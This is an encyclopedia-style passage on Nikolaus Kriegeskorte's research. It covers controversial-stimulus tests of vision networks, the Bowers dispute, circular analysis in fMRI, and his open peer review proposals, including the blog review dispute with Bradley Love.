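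The first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition. Thirty people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could give high ratings to several digits or to none. Golan and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

Kriegeskorte and his colleagues generated images to make pairs of networks disagree. When both were ordinary discriminative networks, the images looked meaningless to people, although each network classified them as digits with high confidence. Adding many non-digit images to one network's training data did not fix this. When a discriminative network was paired with a generative one, people almost always saw the generative model's digit. The best model overall was a deep generative one with a separate network for each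 digit. Giving a discriminative model ten separate networks did not produce the same advantage.

The second experiment used small colour photographs in ten categories, including cats and horses. Participants were split into two groups of 30, and each group saw its own set of 420 controversial images along with 60 ordinary ones. A hybrid model trained with both discriminative and generative objectives performed best of the seven models. It had the same architecture as one of the purely discriminative networks, so the training objective is a plausible reason for its advantage. It may not be the only one, because the hybrid also refined its input in 20 steps before answering.

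The case for generative recognition is weaker in this second experiment. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid did not significantly outperform two discriminative networks trained to resist small misleading changes. On ordinary photographs, a standard discriminative network performed best. In both experiments, every model fell short of the noise ceiling, so people's answers contained regularities that none of the models captured.

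Kriegeskorte now believes that human vision uses both a fast discriminative guess and generative computations that let people learn more from less sensory data. The 2020 results are consistent with this and are strong evidence against the discriminative networks that failed. They do not show the sequence of events in the brain, because the experiments recorded only people's judgements.

### Six networks for faces

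A study from May 2026 controls the comparison better. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, with Kriegeskorte and Golan as joint supervisors, gave six networks the same 16-layer architecture and varied only the training task and images:

- Two networks learned to identify individual faces, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces.
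- Two learned to compress a face and reconstruct it, again one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces.
- One learned inverse rendering, which means working out the shape, skin texture, expression, pose and lighting that produced a computer-generated face.
- One learned to classify ordinary objects in photographs.

The 864 participants each judged 72 pairs of faces, six pairs at a time. They dragged each pair up or down the screen according to how different its two faces looked. The researchers then compared each person's order with the order each network predicted.

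With randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network predicted the judgements significantly better than any other. Differences appeared when the face pairs were chosen to make the networks disagree. The networks that had learned to identify or reconstruct computer-generated faces did worse than the other four. Networks trained on photographs for the same two tasks did better, even though the test faces were computer-generated.

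The ranking changed with the type of face. When the head turned, the inverse-rendering network and the one that reconstructed photographs predicted the controversial pairs best. With photorealistic faces, the network trained to identify people from photographs beat all the others, even on random pairs. Guo and colleagues conclude that inverse rendering, face identification and object classification matched people most robustly across the experiments. These tasks all reward a network for ignoring incidental differences such as lighting. They include both generative and discriminative approaches, whereas the 2020 result favoured generative models.

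### The 2026 review

In their August 2026 review, Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte bring together recent work on choosing stimuli this way. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), they connect it to Bayesian optimal experimental design. In that approach, a researcher assigns each model a probability of being right and picks the stimulus whose result should reduce the uncertainty most. A single response is enough to decide between two equally probable models if their predictions are opposite and noise-free, but it doesn't help if their predictions are the same.

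The 2020 study used the simpler score c because the full calculation is difficult for complex networks. Its exhaustive approach also becomes impractical with many categories. Nine models form 36 pairs, and each pair can be assigned two different digits out of ten in 90 ways, which gives 3,240 combinations. With 1,000 categories there would be about 36 million, so researchers would have to sample them.

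However researchers choose their stimuli, they can only test models that someone has built. Kriegeskorte told the Zuckerman Institute that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong". He found this bittersweet but not discouraging, because some models are clearly less wrong than others.

### The dispute with Jeffrey Bowers

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who also worked on the mimic effect, and his colleagues take such failures more seriously. They argue that deep networks are poor models of human vision and that researchers have oversold the similarities. They say most of the favourable evidence comes from measuring how well a network predicts responses to a collection of photographs, where coincidences of that kind can produce a good match. Networks often fail in controlled experiments, which change one property at a time to rule this out. For example, people depend heavily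 on how the parts of an object fit together, while several well-known networks do not.

Kriegeskorte and 14 colleagues replied in December 2023 with *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor et al., 2023). The paper argues that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network refutes one hypothesis and helps researchers find a better one. It calls for models that account for both controlled experiments and natural conditions. Networks can attempt this because, unlike verbal theories, they perform visual tasks and make predictions for any image.

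The reply draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Doerig and colleagues describe a research programme as a core of assumptions that its members do not test directly, surrounded by a belt of hypotheses that they do. When planets strayed from their predicted paths, for example, astronomers kept Newton's laws and tested the additional hypothesis of an unseen planet. On this view, the use of networks belongs to the core, and researchers should judge it by whether it keeps producing new predictions, some of which turn out to be right.

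Bowers and his colleagues answered that they had never proposed abandoning networks, and that nobody claims one failed model refutes them all. They objected that researchers rely on uncontrolled comparisons and avoid experiments that could prove their claims wrong. They also denied that networks are the best current models of vision. Some older psychological models cannot process a photograph but, in their view, explain more about how people see.

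Bowers is right that the language argument does not defend any particular claim of similarity, since a claim that a certain network resembles the inferior temporal cortex can be wrong in a way that a language can't. Kriegeskorte's own practice partly meets the demand for harder tests, because at least one model must fail on a controversial stimulus. The stimulus may not show why the model failed, however, since the program may change thousands of pixels at once without isolating shape or texture. The face study is closer to what Bowers asks for, because its six networks differ in known ways.

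### Public views on AI

In September 2017, Kriegeskorte told Martineau that AI was progressing rapidly towards human-level intelligence but was "not there quite yet". He said a child seeing an escalator for the first time might recognise it as a moving staircase, work out what it was for and remember it after that one encounter, before she knew the word. He called the AI systems of the time "a little dim by comparison".

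He returned to the subject in *Neuroscience + Artificial Intelligence = NeuroAI*, an undated Zuckerman Institute interview, probably from 2024. He described NeuroAI as a field in which neuroscientists use ideas from AI to explain the brain, and engineers draw on biology to make AI more versatile and efficient. He said that AI systems at the time were good at one thing but generalised less robustly than brains, for instance when a familiar object appeared in an unexpected setting. He doubted that a system that did well in some domains would do well in others, because every system has built-in biases about how to generalise.

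Both judgements reflect the state of AI when he made them. General-purpose AI models now write, program and interpret images within a single system, so "good at one thing" no longer describes them. In August 2026 Kriegeskorte said that models can perform many tasks about as well as people. His scientific question remains, because a model can match human performance without using the brain's computations. He does not discuss AI safety, AI risk, consciousness or governance in any of these three interviews.

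## Circular statistics and open peer review

Researchers usually examine only a small share of a scan's voxels in detail, and how they choose those voxels can make an effect appear where none exists. Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data both to select a result and to test it.

Suppose a researcher tests whether 1,000 voxels respond to faces, and none of them do. The readings are all noise, scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher averages the 100 highest readings, the result will be about 1.75, because the selection kept only voxels where the noise happened to be high. A standard test on those voxels will show a highly significant response to faces. In a second scan of the same person, the same 100 voxels will average close to 0, because the noise is new. Researchers can avoid this error by selecting voxels on one part of the data and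 testing them on another.

### How the error gets into real studies

Few researchers would analyse pure noise, but the same thing can happen in a region that really is active. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) simulated a scan of 18,000 voxels. A block of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C or D. They located the block by mapping where A produced a stronger response than D, correcting properly for the number of voxels tested. They then used the same data to compare A with B inside the region they had found.

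The true difference was zero, so a valid test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations. This test found a difference in 20 of 100. Some voxels at the edge of the region had passed the selection only because noise raised their response to A, and the same noise then made A look stronger than B.

Splitting the data does not help if the selection has already used all of it. In an experiment from the same paper, people looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to choose voxels in the inferior temporal cortex that distinguished any two conditions. They then divided the runs, training a pattern classifier on the odd-numbered ones and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object and the person's task more than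 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Kriegeskorte and his colleagues got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Once they chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the classifier could still identify the kind of object about 75% of the time, but it could no longer identify the task.

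Kriegeskorte and his co-authors recommend splitting fMRI data by whole runs, since measurements within a run share some of their noise. Splitting the data leaves less for the test. Cross-validation recovers most of it by holding out a small part, selecting voxels on the rest, testing on the held-out part, and repeating this with a different part each time. The researcher must select the voxels again in every round. Researchers can also avoid selection by testing every location and correcting for the number of tests, as in a searchlight map.

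Some researchers reuse their data because the selection and the test ask different questions. They might choose voxels with a high total response to A and B, then test the difference between A and B. This is safe only under certain conditions. If noise has variance σ² in each trial and is independent between trials, the covariance between the noise in the total and the noise in the difference is

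σ²/n<sub>A</sub> − σ²/n<sub>B</sub>,

where n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of trials. It is zero only if the numbers are equal. With 40 trials of A and 10 of B it is −0.075σ². The average for B is noisier, so the selection favours voxels where noise has raised B, and the test then underestimates A relative to B. In fMRI, noise also persists from one moment to the next, which can leave a small bias even when the numbers are equal.

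### The 2009 survey

To find out how common the error was, Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined every fMRI study published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis. Another 20 did not describe their methods fully enough to tell whether they did.

The survey counted a paper even if its main claim did not depend on the circular result. It also could not measure how large the distortions were, so the 42% figure is not the share of papers that were wrong.

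Edward Vul and colleagues made a related criticism of social neuroscience at about the same time. Few people disputed how selection bias arises, but the two papers started an argument about which practices it affects and how badly. In 2010, Vul, Kriegeskorte, Russell Poldrack and others published an overview of the issues, which the blogger Neuroskeptic (2010) welcomed in *The A Team Sets fMRI to Rights*.

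The warning has since become standard advice. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a 2019 guide for authors and reviewers, lists circular analysis and gives an example from recordings of single neurons. A treatment has no overall effect, so the researchers group the neurons by their activity before treatment. Activity then seems to rise in the neurons that started low and fall in those that started high. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because an unusually low or high reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

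*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a broader kind of circularity, in which researchers present a consequence of known facts as a new discovery because they never test it against those facts. Rubinov estimates that this affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. Splitting the data would not fix it, since the known facts would shape both halves.

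### Open evaluation

All 57 papers had passed peer review at leading journals. Kriegeskorte and his co-authors noted that circularity tends to make results fit the hypothesis better, which makes them more attractive to authors, reviewers and editors. He also proposed reforming peer review itself.

In *Open evaluation* (Kriegeskorte, 2012), he argues that scientists need a publishing system to give them access to papers and help them decide which ones to read. Open access was already spreading, but evaluation still depended on two to four reviewers, whose reports only the editors and authors saw. Other readers learned only which journal had accepted the paper.

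A journal's prestige says little about any one paper, and it partly sustains itself. Papers in a famous journal attract attention and citations even when they are mediocre, and the citations add to the journal's prestige. Secrecy also allows a reviewer to hold up a competitor's work without having to defend the reasons in public. Kriegeskorte proposed a different process:

1. The authors publish the paper online immediately and ask a senior scientist to act as its editor. This person must not have worked at the same institution or written a paper with them.
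2. The editor invites two to four reviewers, and any other scientist can add a review. All reviews are public and citable, and each reviewer decides whether to sign.
3. A scientist with less time can give a single rating, which takes about 20 seconds. It states how many citations the paper deserves in the two years after its year of publication.
4. The authors can reply or publish a revision, but the original paper and its reviews remain available. Other scientists can review the reviews.
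5. Anyone can write a formula that turns this public evidence into a ranking of papers.

Kriegeskorte suggested one such formula himself. It averages at least eight signed ratings and weights each by the rater's h-index, the largest number h for which that person has h papers with at least h citations each. In a simplified example with two raters, one with an h-index of 40 rates a paper 10 and the other, with an h-index of 10, rates it 2. The plain average is 6, but the weighted average is (40 × 10 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 8.4. A young scientist whose papers have no citations would have no influence on the score. Kriegeskorte acknowledged this and said that others could write formulas without this effect.

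He expected competition between formulas to make the system impossible to game. If a group of friends praised each other's papers, for example, someone could write a formula that gave less weight to ratings within the group. This is plausible, but he presented no test of it, and people could adapt to the new formula.

Kriegeskorte accepted the objection that bad papers would flood the literature, but replied that readers would not come across them unless they searched for them. He also accepted that reviewers might be too kind in signed reviews. He argued that their relative enthusiasm would still be informative, and that a formula could correct for reviewers who were generous to everyone.

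Getting people to take part is a harder problem. The Public Library of Science journals already let readers comment on and rate papers, but few did. Kriegeskorte thought this was because the comments had no consequences. He thought scientists would contribute once reviews counted towards their reputations. He planned to start with ratings of papers that journals had already published. If scientists came to trust these ratings more than journal prestige, they would no longer need journals to certify their work.

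### Eighteen proposals

Kriegeskorte's paper was one of 18 in a collection he edited with Diana Deca of the Technical University of Munich for *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience*. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Future of scientific publishing discussed* (2012) presented the topic as a challenge that brain scientists were well placed to take on, since evaluation steers a whole community's attention.

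In *An emerging consensus for open evaluation*, Kriegeskorte, Walther and Deca (2012) compared the proposals feature by feature and checked their ratings with the contributors. Almost all the proposals supported publishing every review and rating, and continuing to evaluate each paper indefinitely. Most included a score for ranking papers, which different groups could calculate in different ways. Almost all also supported assessing the reviewers, for instance by whether their early judgements matched later opinion.

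The contributors disagreed about whether some private review should come before publication, and whether a paper should receive an "approved" label after an initial round of public review. Signed reviews were central to five proposals, while relying on them was strongly discouraged in another. The editors called the overall agreement a consensus, but the contributors had all chosen to write about open evaluation, and scientists who preferred confidential review had little reason to contribute.

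### Reviews on a blog

Without waiting for such a system, Kriegeskorte encouraged scientists to post preprints, which are papers made public before a journal has accepted them. He argued in *The selfish scientist's guide to preprint posting* (Kriegeskorte, 2016) that doing so benefits the authors themselves. He also used his own blog to post reviews he had written for journals when the paper was available as a preprint.

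One of these reviews caused a public dispute in January 2019. In *Measures of neural similarity*, Bradley Love, then at University College London, and his group examined which measure best captures how similar two brain states are, a choice that also matters for RSA. They concluded that the best measure was the same across brain regions but changed with the task. A journal rejected the paper, and Kriegeskorte, one of the reviewers, posted his review on 9 January, according to the date in the link in the podcast Everything Hertz's notes on the case.

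In *An Open Review of Niko Kriegeskorte*, Love argued that a preprint does not entitle a reviewer to publish a journal review as a blog post. By Love's account, Kriegeskorte emailed immediately after the rejection to say that he would publish the review. The authors could no longer influence the editor with a reply, and had not yet had time to publish elsewhere. Love did not object to comments on preprints or to journals publishing reviews when they accept a paper, but objected that Kriegeskorte alone had chosen when and where to publish the review, whereas existing forms of open review had everyone's consent. Love also thought that the review missed the paper's main question and judged the paper by Kriegeskorte's own interests.

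The first author, postdoctoral researcher Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, was more measured. In *Sebastian's Thoughts on Open Review* (2019), he welcomed criticism of the preprint but said that a formal review by a leader in the field carries more weight than an informal comment. Reviewers at the next journal might read it and no longer judge the paper independently. Nobody had notified the junior authors.

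In his 2012 paper, Kriegeskorte made the general case for public review. He compared writing a public review to standing up to comment on a conference talk. He argued that reviewers are experts, largely paid by the public, and that other readers lose the benefit of their work if it stays secret. In his view, a secret reviewer can stop a paper with an argument that would persuade nobody else, whereas a public reviewer must persuade the community and risks their reputation if the argument is careless or self-serving.

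These are good reasons for criticising a preprint in public, but they do not fully answer Love. In Kriegeskorte's proposed system, a review has no power over publication, and the authors can reply in the same place. The review of Love's paper had contributed to a rejection before anyone else could read the review. The 2012 paper suggested that journal reviewers could publish their reports, but after the reviewed paper had appeared and with changes to reflect its final version. It also warned that blogs are a poor place to keep reviews permanently, because their owners can delete them.

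Love's objection would have much less force against a review written independently of any journal. Reviewers can also improve the timing by posting their reviews of preprints when they send them to the journal, as Nastase describes in *Open reviews*, so the authors can see the criticism before the editor decides. The authors still have no say in whether the review becomes public. Some journals also forbid reviewers from posting their reviews, as Popov (2024) found in *Taking a stand on open peer review* after asking an editor for permission.

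### What journals have adopted

Journals have adopted the public reports more readily than the rest of the proposal. *Nature* now publishes the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies with every accepted research paper submitted on or after 16 June 2025. According to Springer Nature's *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025), authors had been able to opt for this since 2020. Reviewers remain anonymous unless they choose to be named.

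The *Journal of Neuroscience*, another of the five journals in the 2009 survey, began publishing reviews in October 2023 but lets authors and reviewers opt out. Both journals still review papers before publication, and neither publishes the reviews of papers it rejects.

The journal *eLife* has gone further. Since 2023, it has published the preprints its editors send for review, along with the reviews, whatever the reviewers conclude, as FQxI's *Rethinking Gatekeeping in Science* explains. This removes the reviewers' power to block a paper, as Kriegeskorte wanted, but the editors still choose which papers are reviewed. Researchers at the Montreal Neurological Institute can use a platform that publishes first and arranges peer review afterwards, according to MNI Open Research's *General Questions*.

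It is hard to say how much of this is due to Kriegeskorte. The publisher BMC was naming reviewers and releasing the history of papers as early as 1999, long before his proposal. None of these journals' policies includes his more distinctive idea, a public store of ratings that anyone can combine with their own formula.

Most reviewers have not taken up signing either. The Transmitter's *JNeurosci joins open peer review trend but keeps opt-out* cites a 2019 study of five journals in which fewer than 10% of referees signed their reports, although publishing anonymous reports did not make scientists less willing to review. Sabine Kastner, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, told the magazine that junior reviewers may fear for their careers if they criticise in public, and that a prominent scientist's comments may have too much influence. Participation is also low outside journals.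 PCI C Neuro, a group of neuroscientists who review preprints for free, reports that only 5% of preprints on the server bioRxiv receive public comments there.
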